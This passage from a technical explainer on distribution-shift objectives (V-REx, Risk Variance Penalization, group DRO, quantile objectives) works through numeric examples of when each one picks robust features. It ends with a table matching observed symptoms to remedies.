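A model with the same loss in every domain has no variance penalty, so each value is also the highest equal loss that would score no worse under the objective. With β = 10, a model with a loss of 0.8 in all three domains would score better under V-REx, although every domain would be worse off. Slightly lowering the loss in the best domain alone would even increase the V-REx objective. In the example, this happens whenever β exceeds 2.5, and for Risk Variance Penalization when λ exceeds about 1.08. In effect, the best domain then has a negative weight. Jo and colleagues describe the work of Krueger and colleagues as extending group DRO from ordinary mixtures to combinations that allow negative weights.

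Negative weights also let these methods extrapolate. Suppose a classifier can read digits by their shape, with an error rate of 25% in every domain, or by their colour, with error rates of 10% and 20% in two sources. In a new domain where colour is misleading, relying on it would give an error rate of 90%. Ordinary training chooses colour because its mean error across the sources is 15%, and group DRO also chooses it because its worst source error is 20%.

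V-REx selects shape if β is above 40, and Risk Variance Penalization does so if λ is above 2. With a normal fit, the quantile objective selects colour at α = 0.9 but shape at α = 0.95. Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on coloured digits of this kind and found it far more accurate than ordinary training in the reversed domain. This test suits V-REx because the two sources differ in the same cue that later reverses. If colour had an error rate of 10% in both sources, its variance across them would be zero and V-REx would select colour at any β.

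These objectives therefore need labelled examples from several domains to compute the losses, and a record of each example's domain to compare them across domains. With only one source domain, the variance is zero for every model and both penalties disappear.

A variance estimated from only three sources is imprecise. With the 95% interval given earlier for three domains, the 90% quantile in the example could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 2.5, even if the mean were known exactly.

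A variance penalty has almost no effect when a large network fits every source perfectly, because the training losses then barely differ. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* shows a similar problem for group DRO. If one source is harder than the others, perhaps because its labels are noisy, the only way to equalise the losses is to make the others worse. Comparing each source's loss with the lowest loss achievable on that source would help to detect this case.

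### Choosing a remedy

The table starts from what a modeller can observe on source data or held-out domains.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case examples look impossible, and a larger radius hurts real domains | The ball includes points far from any real data | A set that follows the geometry of the data | Some source examples that resemble the new domain |
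| The same, but the source has no examples like the new domain | The shift needs new points, and free movement creates unrealistic ones | A diffusion-based set | A generative model that extrapolates well, and a suitable budget |
| Worst-case examples from different classes look alike | The radii are too large for the distance between the classes | One ball per class, with smaller radii | Sources that agree on the relation between input and label |
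| A rare group does badly when it becomes common or changes | The ball has one radius and no separate control of group proportions | A hierarchical set | Group labels for the training data |
| Losses differ between sources although the average is good | The objective does not compare domains | V-REx, Risk Variance Penalization or a quantile objective | Several labelled domains that differ in the relevant way |
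| Training losses are near zero everywhere, but held-out domains differ | The network has fitted the training data too closely | Stronger regularisation before any of these objectives | Held-out data from every source |
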